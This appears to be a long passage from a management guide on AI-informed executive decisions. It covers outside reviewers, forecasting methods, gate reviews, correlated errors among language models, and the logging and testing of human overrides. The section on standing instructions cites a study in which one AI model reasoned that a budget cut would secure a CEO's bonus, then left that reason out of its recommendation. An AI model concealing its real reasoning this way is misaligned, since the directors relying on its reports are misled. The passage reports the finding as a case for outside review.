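The system then monitored every meeting. It measured how long people spoke, how often they challenged one another and how fast they agreed, but made no recommendations. Afterwards it reported the patterns without naming anyone. Within four meetings, the two most talkative people's share of the speaking time fell from nearly two-thirds to well under half. The board sent two recommendations back for more evidence, and contested items took about twice as long to settle. IoD also reports that the gap between what directors wrote privately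 and what they said aloud almost disappeared.

That last result would be the most impressive if it meant that directors had started voicing their doubts, but they may also have stopped writing them down because they knew the system could read their notes. The trial involved one unnamed company with no comparison group, and the only account comes from someone who helped to run it. Directors might have shared the time more evenly if a secretary had timed them and reported the same figures. Hutcheson himself said that the early findings needed traceable records rather than AI.

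The system also did not account for how important the factories were to the surrounding town, where the company was the largest employer within a hundred miles. A third-generation family director raised this, and the board changed how it introduced the automation.

### Choosing a method

Collecting people's first judgments privately is the best way to find out what they already know, because neither the AI output nor the boss has influenced them yet. A premortem works well as a second step, since it prompts people to raise awkward facts that a numerical estimate leaves out. Speaking in reverse order of seniority needs no extra resources, but it works only if the others don't already know the leader's view. An AI facilitator that prompts quiet members is promising for online discussions, though the evidence comes from strangers choosing between fictional candidates.

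Assigned devil's advocates and AI critics are better at testing an argument than at revealing what colleagues think. They are most useful when the private judgments show that everyone agrees. If those judgments show a disagreement, the chair should give the time to the people who hold it. To check whether a session did more than perform disagreement, the chair can list the facts it produced that weren't in the AI output. A single new fact, such as the one about the hotel chain, could change the decision, so it would be more useful than twelve objections that add none.

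## Bringing in people from outside

Private judgments and premortems draw out only what somebody in the group already knows. If nobody at the oven company has ever closed a factory, the executives won't learn from each other how often closures save as much as their sponsors promise. An outsider may have experience with closures, separate information about demand, or no bonus that depends on the decision. The people who would live with the closure also know things about its effects that the executives have never needed to find out.

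### Four kinds of outsider

Independent experts are most useful when a dispute has an answer that somebody can check. Chris Rudge, for example, could spot the invented sources in Deloitte's welfare report. But expertise is narrow. A forecasting specialist might find the duplicate orders in the oven company's data and still not know whether its sales team can win the hotel contract.

Non-executive directors sit on the board without running the company. They can remove the chief executive, so their questions are harder to ignore than a consultant's. But they depend on papers that the executives wrote, much as the Bank of England's external committee members relied on a shared forecast. They also become insiders over time. The UK Corporate Governance Code lists serving more than nine years on a board as one sign that a director may no longer be independent.

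Peer reviewers do similar work in another organisation. An operations chief who has closed two plants elsewhere will remember costs that others forget, such as paying skilled staff to stay until the last shift. Companies can't show their plans to a competitor, so they may need someone retired or from another industry. Public bodies have less trouble finding peers, though reviewers may go easy on one another if they expect their own projects to be reviewed next.

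People affected by a decision aren't neutral and shouldn't be expected to be. A worker at Eastfield has a reason to dispute the forecast, but can also explain, as well as any expert, which machines won't survive a move and what the closure would do to the town. The timing of consultation matters most for this group. West Midlands Police consulted local Jewish residents only after recommending the fan ban, too late for their answers to influence it.

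### Who chooses and pays the outsider

An outsider who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) measured how much this matters in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements unannounced. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

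Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than repeat measurements to show compliance. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both arrangements, so it didn't come just from finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new arrangement then polluted less.

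The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random selection achieved alone. Someone can also measure a chimney again the next week, which isn't possible with a merger. Still, a company can copy most of the arrangement. The audit committee could pick the outsider, pay a fixed fee from its own budget and have someone else repeat a sample of the calculations. At the oven company, the COO could suggest names but shouldn't choose the outsider.

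### When outsiders arrive and what they see

Norway brings in outside reviewers twice on its largest public projects. According to the Concept Research Programme, which studies the scheme, the first review comes before the Cabinet chooses a concept and the second before Parliament funds the project. The finance ministry has a standing agreement with seven groups of advisers to carry out the reviews. At the first review, for example, reviewers can still ask whether the country needs a bridge or a better ferry, whereas by the second they are mostly discussing the bridge's price.

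Executives should bring in an outsider while people can still add options. The outsider should write down a first view before reading the company's analysis. They then need the source data, the discarded AI runs and every prompt, including the standing instructions that tell an AI system what role to play.

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) shows why those instructions matter. The researchers asked eight AI models how much of an investment budget a fictional company should cut. A cut would raise short-term profit and could help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. The researchers changed two sentences in the standing instructions so that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Models reporting to the chief executive recommended a cut 8.1 percentage points larger when the company was about to miss the bonus target than when it was about to narrowly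 clear it. The difference was 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor.

The gap between those two figures narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the gap between the chief executive and the other two roles combined was significant. Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive. But in one trial, a model calculated in its reasoning that a cut would secure the bonus, then mentioned only risks and returns in its recommendation. A director who read only the recommendation would have had no reason to suspect anything. An outsider with the prompts can run the question again with a different reporting line.

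The decision owner should answer an outsider's findings in writing, as they would a recorded objection. Both sides should agree at the start on what the outsider may publish, a question AI companies also face with outside evaluators of their models. The agreement should at least bar the company from quoting the outsider's support without also releasing their reservations.

### Starting from how similar projects turned out

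Reference-class forecasting uses other organisations' experience. It starts with the results of similar past projects and at first sets aside whatever seems special about the new one. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects large enough to be informative and narrow enough to be comparable, works out the spread of their results, and then decides where the new project belongs in that spread.

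Flyvbjerg, the planning scholar who brought the method into practice, describes its first use, on British transport projects that included Edinburgh's trams. Planners had estimated a base cost of £255 million for one tram line and added 25% for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. Judging by earlier rail projects, they needed to add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. Those additions gave budgets of £357 million and £400 million, and calculating them did not require finding a mistake in the engineers' drawings.

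The UK made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park compared 39 transport projects approved after that date with an earlier Treasury-commissioned study of 50 large public projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. She also compared the British projects with 68 in the US, where planners didn't use the method. British budgets were supposed to have a 50% chance of being enough, compared with 70% for American budgets.

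| | UK, with the method | US, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Promised chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Projects that did | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Worst overrun | 176% | 127% |

The American shortfall is too large to put down to chance. The British result is less certain, because 39 coin tosses would produce at least as many heads about one time in ten. The method also did little for the extreme cases, as the worst overrun shows. A bigger budget reduces overruns without making anything cheaper to build. It still helps decision owners by showing them the likely price before they choose, but some managers will spend a generous contingency simply because they have it.

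Park's data left out cancelled projects and cost increases during planning, and her baseline came from a different mix of projects. The eight privately financed projects in her sample showed no improvement. But Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that the general approach beat the most common forecasting methods on real project data, for both cost and time.

Flyvbjerg saw little potential for the method where planners deliberately lowball their estimates to win approval. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired it, thought it could correct deliberate distortion too, provided an independent body did the checking. Park's results favour Kahneman's view, though planners who know that someone will add 40% can submit a lower estimate to begin with. This is a good reason to let an outsider choose the reference class before anyone knows which class would give the most convenient forecast.

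At the oven company, an outsider could collect 20 past factory closures and compare the promised savings with what the companies achieved. If companies typically achieved 70% of the promised savings, the COO's figure of €200,000 a week would fall to €140,000. That would weaken the case for closing Eastfield even if the AI system's demand forecast were perfect.

### Gate reviews of major public projects

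A gate review is a short outside inspection when a project is about to commit more money. The British government developed the system in the late 1990s, and Australia and New Zealand adopted it. The Australian state of Victoria's version has six gates, from the first strategic case to a final check on whether the project delivered the promised benefits. At each gate, a team from outside the project reads the documents and interviews people for three or four days. It then gives a confidential report, with a red, amber or green rating, to the senior executive responsible for the project.

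The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Planning, Delivery and Benefits Realisation of Major Asset Investment* (2013) examined how the state's treasury had managed the system, under which outside teams had carried out almost 500 reviews since 2003. Agencies told the auditors that the reviews were good and helped them. But the treasury had let agencies assess their own risk, and 62 projects worth A$4.3 billion never entered the process. Nearly 70% of the projects that did enter completed two gates or fewer, and none completed all six. The final gate, which would have shown whether the earlier advice was sound, accounted for only 4% of reviews between 2007 and 2012.

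Victoria's treasury had claimed savings of at least A$1 billion. Its calculation assumed that reviewers found every problem and that agencies carried out every recommendation, but the treasury hadn't tracked whether agencies did so. From late 2010, the state required action plans for the most important recommendations on its riskiest projects, and the treasurer had to approve each major step. Those changes addressed the main weakness, which was that executives could ignore a red rating.

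Executives can also influence a project's rating. iTnews' *Federal agencies game ICT project reviews* reports that Australia's national auditor found federal agencies could avoid red and amber ratings by redefining a project's goals or deferring its review. An outside reviewer therefore needs a fixed review date and a written statement of the project's original goals.

Norway's results are more encouraging. In an early assessment, the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF reported that 80% of projects stayed within the cost limit Parliament had approved, which it considered very good by earlier standards. But the reviewers help to set that limit, so part of the success may come from more realistic limits, as with the British budgets.

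Confidential reports encourage project staff to be frank, but they leave everyone else uninformed. Britain now publishes ratings for its major projects. At the end of March 2026, 34 projects were rated red, 109 amber and 29 green, according to Infrastructure Intelligence's *NISTA gives Major Project Portfolio update*. NISTA, the government body that oversees these projects, treats the ratings as early warnings, not verdicts. A company could make a similar compromise by giving its whole board the rating and recommendations while keeping interview notes private.

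### When the outsider uses a similar AI model

Suppose the oven company hires a consultant to test its AI demand forecast, and the consultant asks a chatbot. The chatbot may repeat the forecast's mistake, even if the two AI systems come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

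Adding more models therefore helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous they were right only 91% of the time. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

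Forecasting is closer to what executives do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. By the formula above, averaging the three is worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are now old, but newer evidence is similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors stayed correlated across two kinds of AI judge, and when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier models.

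Choosing a model from another developer does little to reduce shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how often two models both accept the same false claim, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the judgments, that rate rose slightly.

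A more accurate second model can be a better choice than a merely different one. If both models accept a share *p* of false claims and their errors have a correlation of *r*, they accept the same false claim at a rate of *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, reducing *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers that rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 and reducing *p* to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%.

Several models can still be better than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges checking product labels was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it did better than any single judge on it. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families didn't make errors independent when every model received the same prompt. This is another reason for outsiders to frame the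 question themselves before they see the company's wording.

A second opinion from another chatbot may be particularly unhelpful on strategy. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested models on seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly preferred the fashionable option, such as long-term over short-term plans, whatever the company's circumstances. Agreement between two models may therefore show executives only that a strategy is popular.

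People who share an AI tool don't necessarily end up thinking alike, though. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that the code in data-science contest entries had become more similar in wording but not in approach. So banning outsiders from using AI would be excessive, but they should say which model they used and for what, and at least one piece of their evidence should come from a source no model supplied, such as a call to the hotel chain.

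### Delay, secrecy and cover

Outside review takes time and money, though often less than executives fear. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Using Gateway reviews to support public sector projects*, New Zealand carries out 25 to 30 gate reviews a year for about NZ$2 million in total, or roughly NZ$65,000 to NZ$80,000 each. At Eastfield, each week of delay costs €200,000 in lost savings, so starting a review alongside the AI analysis is far cheaper than waiting until the COO has decided. Routine decisions don't justify even the cheaper review. According to the UK government's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities*, Britain cut the number of projects under central oversight from more than 200 to around 80 in April 2026 so that its experts could concentrate on the hardest ones.

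Confidentiality is a stronger objection to consulting outsiders. News of a planned takeover can move share prices, and a rumour of closure can send a factory's best staff looking for other work. Confidentiality agreements help with experts and peers, and an expert can supply the record of similar takeovers without knowing the target's name. Neither measure works for the affected workers, who can't comment on a plan they haven't heard of. The executives have to accept some risk of a leak or admit that they are deciding without consulting the workers.

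Layers of review can also leave nobody clearly responsible. The Office for Value for Money's *Value for money study* says that "convoluted decision-making and assurance structures blur accountability" in Britain's largest projects. But the National Audit Office (2025) wants stronger checks on whether such projects are affordable and feasible before ministers approve them. The two positions are compatible if a single outside team reports to one accountable person, who still makes the decision.

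The most cynical use of outsiders is as cover for a decision already made. A leader hires a respected expert, allows two weeks for the work and tells the board that independent experts support the plan. The best defence is a dated record of which options were still open when the outsider arrived. If the outsider also approves any summary of their advice, directors can see whether the leader wanted help making the decision or only an endorsement of it.

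## Checking whether people use their right to disagree

The oven company's charter lets four senior people record an objection. If none of them does so for two years, the decisions may have been sound, or the four may have been too busy to check them or unwilling to disagree with the COO. The company can tell these explanations apart only if it keeps suitable records and occasionally tests its reviewers.

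### What to record

When someone rejects an AI recommendation, companies usually record the final decision but not always the disagreement, according to Kaan Esendemir, a designer of corporate AI systems quoted in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*. Anyone who reads the file later can see that a factory stayed open, but not who doubted the forecast or why. An entry for the sales director's objection at the oven company could look like this:

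| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the AI system forecast | 390,000 ovens a year; model version, prompts and past errors attached |
| What the objector saw | All the shared material, on 11 January, after writing down her own estimate of 420,000 |
| Her reason | A hotel chain may order 30,000 ovens a year |
| The reply | COO: the chain hasn't signed. Audit committee chair: similar deals have fallen through |
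| What was decided | Closure, on 22 February; hold called on 24 February |
| Later result | Whether the chain signed; orders from March to May, compared with both estimates |

The second row shows whether her estimate was independent of the forecast. The last row is the easiest to leave blank, because the result arrives months later, when people are busy with other work. The head of internal audit can fill it in at the reviews already in the charter. The company also needs similar entries for decisions that nobody contested, or it will have nothing to compare the objections with.

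The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that these institutions record and analyse every override and audit a sample of decisions, for example 10%. An executive team that makes thirty large decisions a year can review all of them. A company with no log of overrides could start as People Managing People suggests, by picking three processes in which AI affects important decisions, counting the documented overrides from the past six months and finding out what happened after each one.

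### Polish job centres

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a brief on human oversight, describes a system that people had the authority to override but seldom did. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. It scored 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview. About a third of people were placed in the lowest group, for which most centres had little help to offer. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the result.

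Counsellors changed the result in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170, according to early ministry data reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half the counsellors had changed a result at least once, which means many of them knew how.

Counsellors had very little time to consider each result. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. At one short-staffed office, which saw 60 to 70 people a day, an interview took about seven minutes. The following year, 69% of interviews nationally took four minutes or less. Unlike those who accepted a result, counsellors who wanted to change it also had to type a justification and saw a reminder that the software recorded every change.

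The EDPS adds that counsellors lacked training and clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which the EDPS cites on the case, doesn't mention a ban but reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

The job centres accepted more than 99% of the algorithm's results, yet in a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44% of centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Some of the disagreement didn't show up in the override statistics. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Counsellors could influence the score because they chose which of the standard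 answers best matched what a person had told them.

These workarounds didn't necessarily help the unemployed. In their earlier study, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe counsellors making sure a homeless person was placed in the lowest group, regardless of their score. Nobody could appeal against the result, and because the counsellors hid the workaround, managers had no stated reason to review. In executive decisions, the equivalent is an analyst who distrusts a forecast and quietly adjusts the inputs until the answer looks right. A company should therefore log changes to the inputs as well as objections to the output.

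*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well frontline staff can oversee an algorithm. Better training alone would probably not have fixed the problem. The government decided to scrap the system after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018.

### VioGén and the 95% agreement rate

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of further violence in domestic abuse cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which found that officers followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. It accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but asks how much independent judgment the officers were exercising.

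The officers disagreed with their system almost nine times as often as the Polish counsellors did with theirs. That doesn't show that they checked it more carefully, since VioGén may have made more mistakes. It also doesn't show that a 95% acceptance rate was too high. For example, two hypothetical companies could each receive 200 recommendations and have a reviewer who accepts 95% of them.

| | Good model, careful reviewer | Poor model, idle reviewer |
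|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 40 |
| Objections | 10 | 10 |
| Objections that are justified | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 38 |

The idle reviewer objects to one recommendation in twenty at random, so she catches two of the 40 wrong ones and needlessly contests eight of the right ones. Her agreement rate is the same as the careful reviewer's. A company that set a target of, say, 10% disagreement would make matters worse, because both reviewers could meet it by contesting things that didn't matter. The EDPS checklist suggests tracking both how often people override a system and how often they detect errors, and the second measure is much more informative.

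A very high override rate is also a warning sign. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly shouldn't be used until it's fixed.

### Planted errors

Reviewers can be tested directly, as airport screeners are. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screeners whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who supervise automated decisions. Such tests can reveal errors like those in an experiment the EDPS describes, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were.

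A company could plant a few errors in practice versions of old board papers. Some should be false facts, such as a supplier that doesn't exist, and others should be missing options, which fact-checking alone won't reveal. Five errors are enough for a rough test, because a reviewer who normally catches half of such errors would miss all five only about 3% of the time.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 6 of 10 planted errors in a set of papers, along with 9 real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, those 9 are about 60% of the real errors, so there were probably about 15 and about 6 remain. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot, which they often will be, because people can only plant errors they can think of.

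Nobody should make a live decision from a paper that contains a deliberate mistake. The EDPS checklist limits these tests to situations where they won't harm anyone or make the reviewers' work worse. Staff should also know that tests take place, though not when, or they may reasonably feel that the company has set a trap.

### Blind second judgments

The EDPS describes two ways for a second person to check a decision. The second person can review what the first decided, or both can judge the case without knowing each other's answers. Separate judgments take more work but are a better test of whether the first reviewer is thinking independently, provided the second person doesn't see the AI output either.

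Suppose the usual reviewers accept 95% of an AI system's recommendations, while colleagues who judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendations agree with the system in 80%. The 15-point gap suggests that seeing the recommendation changes people's answers. The change may still be for the better, since the system may be better than the colleagues, and people often make results worse when they overrule a good algorithm. If the colleagues agree with the system 94% of the time, the high acceptance rate is much less worrying.

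The checklist also recommends occasionally testing how well people decide without the system. This matters more as AI improves. A manager who has accepted the last 98 recommendations, perhaps rightly, has had little practice at deciding alone, and nobody will notice this lack of practice until the system makes a serious mistake.

### Comparing contested and uncontested decisions

If objections contain useful information, contested decisions should turn out badly more often than uncontested ones. Suppose a company follows 20 AI recommendations despite objections and 6 fail, while 10 of 100 uncontested recommendations fail. The failure rates are 30% and 10%. If objections were unrelated to failure, 6 or more of the 16 failures would be in the contested group less than 3% of the time. With half as many decisions of each kind and the same failure rates, the evidence would be weaker, because a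 result like that would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Most executive teams will therefore need several years of records, or will have to combine similar decisions from several departments.

The comparison is incomplete because, when an objection succeeds, the company never finds out what the original recommendation would have led to. If the decision owner accepts the best objections and overrules the weakest, only the weak ones remain in the comparison, and the objectors look less perceptive than they are. For small, reversible decisions, such as the price of a spare part, a company can get round this by choosing at random which contested recommendations to follow, but no board would do that when deciding whether to close a factory.

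It also helps to ask what the objector predicted. If Eastfield loses money for reasons unrelated to hotels, the sales director's objection deserves no credit.

### Why people keep quiet

In Poland, an override created a record that somebody might later have to defend, while accepting the result created none. The same imbalance exists in a boardroom, where a manager who follows the AI and turns out to be wrong can blame the forecast, but one who overrules it and is wrong can blame only their own judgment. The EDPS notes that people may hold back from overriding a system for fear of what happens if it later proves right.

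Research suggests that people have reason to be cautious about speaking up at work. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. Their most common fear was that others would think badly of them. Ethan Burris found in 2012 that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of those practices. In a 2001 study of 180 employees, Scott Seibert and colleagues found slower progress in pay and promotion among those who voiced concerns more often. People with stalled careers may complain more, so the last result doesn't prove that speaking up caused the slower progress.

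The penalties look much harsher for employees who allege fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Accusing an employer of fraud is far more hostile than doubting a sales forecast, so this figure greatly overstates the risk for an ordinary objector. But an ordinary objector has less legal protection, because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of wrongdoing.

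People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to review the notices, but their performance targets were based on how many they issued. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness when using AI recommendations. Some people will have objected before, as Maria Park did at Krafton, and learned that it made no difference.

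### Protecting people who object

A promise not to punish objectors gives them little protection if the decision owner also sets their bonuses. The strongest protection is a reporting line that the decision owner doesn't control. At the oven company, the factory manager could send an objection to the COO and the chair of the audit committee at the same time, and somebody other than the COO could approve the factory manager's pay and appraisal for the following two years. The EDPS checklist similarly calls for a formal mechanism that lets operators halt a system without risk of reprisal.

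Retaliation is often too mild to break a rule, as when Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass off its Enron work. A company can look for such retaliation by comparing objectors' later pay, promotions, assignments and departures with those of similar colleagues who stayed quiet. Human resources staff could collect the data and report to the board, so that the leaders involved don't control the findings.

The numbers will usually be too small to be conclusive. If 30% of comparable colleagues win promotion and only one of 12 objectors does, chance alone would produce one or fewer promotions about one time in twelve. This result justifies reading the 12 files, but not accusing anyone.

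People also need to see that an objection can change a decision. A short internal account of a case where one did, published with the objector's permission, is better evidence than a poster inviting people to speak up. Because most objections will fail, the company should also include a few careful ones that failed where the people who raised them later did well. These measures follow from the reasons people give for staying silent, but little direct evidence shows which measure works best for AI-informed decisions.

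### When logging makes people defensive

Logging objections can discourage them, as the Polish software did, or produce useless ones. A cautious manager may object to everything, so that the file shows a warning whatever happens, or write so vaguely that no result could prove them wrong. Decision owners can do the same in their replies, because everyone involved knows that a lawyer may read the log one day, as a judge read Changhan Kim's messages about ChatGPT.

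The simplest remedy is to have reviewers also give a one-sentence reason when they accept a recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases, so that objecting no longer creates extra work or an unusual record. The form should be short and ask for a prediction, such as "orders will exceed 410,000", because a prediction is harder to fudge than an opinion. Someone who objects to everything will then build up a long list of wrong predictions.

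What the company does after a failure will probably matter more than the form. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The EDPS wants failures to lead to an investigation of causes, including workload and poor design, instead of a search for a scapegoat. If the company first uses the log to discipline a reviewer who missed an error, reviewers will write later entries to defend themselves at a disciplinary hearing. Leaders still have to answer for their decisions, but the company can judge those separately from the routine review of who spotted what.

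Some conversations should stay off the record. A junior analyst who is unsure about a figure should be able to ask a colleague informally, and can record an objection later if the answer isn't convincing.

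## Holding leaders to account for results

A board reviewing an AI-informed decision a year later knows how the leader made it and how it turned out. Because luck also affects results, they may not reflect how carefully the leader decided. The board has to decide how much weight to give the process and the result when it sets the leader's pay or considers a replacement.

### Why results deserve weight

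A chatbot can now produce a lot of paperwork with little effort, so a careless director's records can look just like a careful one's. If care makes any difference, their results should still differ, though the difference may take years to show.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, set out the arguments for judging US intelligence analysts on their process and for judging them on their results. People who favour judging results worry that process accountability decays into "Potemkin-village facades" that deflect awkward questions from outsiders. They also worry that analysts may try to convince their superiors that they are rigorous, using effort that could go into understanding events. Analysts judged on accuracy, they argue, are free to use methods that no guideline mentions.

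Judging results can also help dissenters. Someone who takes an unpopular position may suffer at first, for example by getting a reputation for poor analysis, but a record showing that they were right can later make up for it. Maria Park's predictions at Krafton would have scored well.

### Luck and the fear of blame

The first argument against holding leaders to account for results is that results depend partly on luck. In the economic model that Tetlock and Mellers use, a result *y* is the sum of an employee's effort *a* and random noise *e*, and pay is *w* = *s* + *by*, where *s* is a fixed salary and *b* is the bonus rate. Suppose a manager's good work adds €1 million to a division's annual profit, luck typically moves the profit by €5 million in either direction, and the bonus rate is 2%. The good work earns the manager €20,000, while luck adds or removes about €100,000. People prefer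 a fixed salary more strongly as results get noisier.

Fear of blame can also distort decisions. Forecasters may copy the consensus because they think they are less likely to be fired for a mistake their peers also made. A leader who has backed a failing project has a reason to keep funding it, because closing it would mean admitting that it failed.

Leaders can manipulate results as well. Tetlock and Mellers cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They kept earnings rising steadily by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services they hadn't yet received, at a cost to the company. A leader judged on AI-assisted forecasts could choose easy things to predict, or describe a wrong forecast as "just off on timing".

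Some predictions are hard to score. If an executive warns that a supplier will fail and the company switches to another, the warning may look wrong because the company acted on it. Even when results are clear, accountability may only replace one kind of error with another. An executive who is punished for missing good acquisitions but gets no better information will probably make more bad ones.

Judging people by results can also penalise those who raise justified doubts. Joseph Brazel and colleagues reported in 2016 that supervisors rated auditors lower when the auditors' well-founded extra checks cost money and found nothing wrong. A colleague who insists on testing a forecast that turns out to be sound could be marked down in the same way.

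### Scoring ten forecasts

A Brier score helps to separate judgment from luck, but it takes more results than most leaders produce in a year. For yes-or-no forecasts, the score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

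Suppose a leader backs ten AI forecasts and accepts the system's estimate that each has an 80% chance of coming true. A colleague dissents and puts the chance at 60% for each. Six of the ten forecasts come true.

| | Leader (80%) | Dissenter (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each forecast that came true | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Score for each forecast that didn't | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Average over all ten | 0.28 | 0.24 |

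The leader scored slightly worse than someone who said 50% every time would have. The dissenter did better because confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty, and the leader made four. She couldn't have improved her expected score by exaggerating her doubts, because people score best on average when they give the probability they really believe.

But the leader may have been right to say 80%. If each event really had an 80% chance of happening and the events were unrelated, six or fewer would happen about 12% of the time. A policy of dismissing every leader with a score this bad would therefore dismiss about one in eight sound forecasters. If one more forecast had come true, the leader and the dissenter would have tied at 0.22.

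Bad luck is a much less plausible excuse when there are more forecasts to judge. If a forecaster gave each of 50 unrelated events an 80% chance, and those probabilities were accurate, 30 or fewer of the events would happen less than once in a thousand attempts. Related events provide less evidence. Ten sales forecasts for the same recession are closer to one forecast than to ten, because the recession affects them all.

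The score also weights all forecasts equally, however much money depends on them, and it measures the accuracy of the probabilities rather than the quality of the decisions. A leader can be right to reject a product with a 70% chance of success if failure would bankrupt the company.

### What happens when people must justify their process

Most early experiments favoured judging people on process. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to predict other people's attitudes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that participants who had to answer for their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no advice. However, process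 accountability also made participants more likely to take irrelevant information into account.

*Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to stop people from putting more money into losing projects. Among the most effective were making failure less threatening and setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it. Judging people on how they made the decision also reduced their commitment to the losing project, while judging them on the outcome tended to increase it.

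That last finding is now doubtful. *Deescalation strategies*, a page in FORRT's online record of replications, reports that one attempt to repeat the study, published in 2021, failed. The researchers first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. The evidence for the underlying problem is slightly better. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment found that people put more money into a failing choice if they had made it themselves, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for his results.

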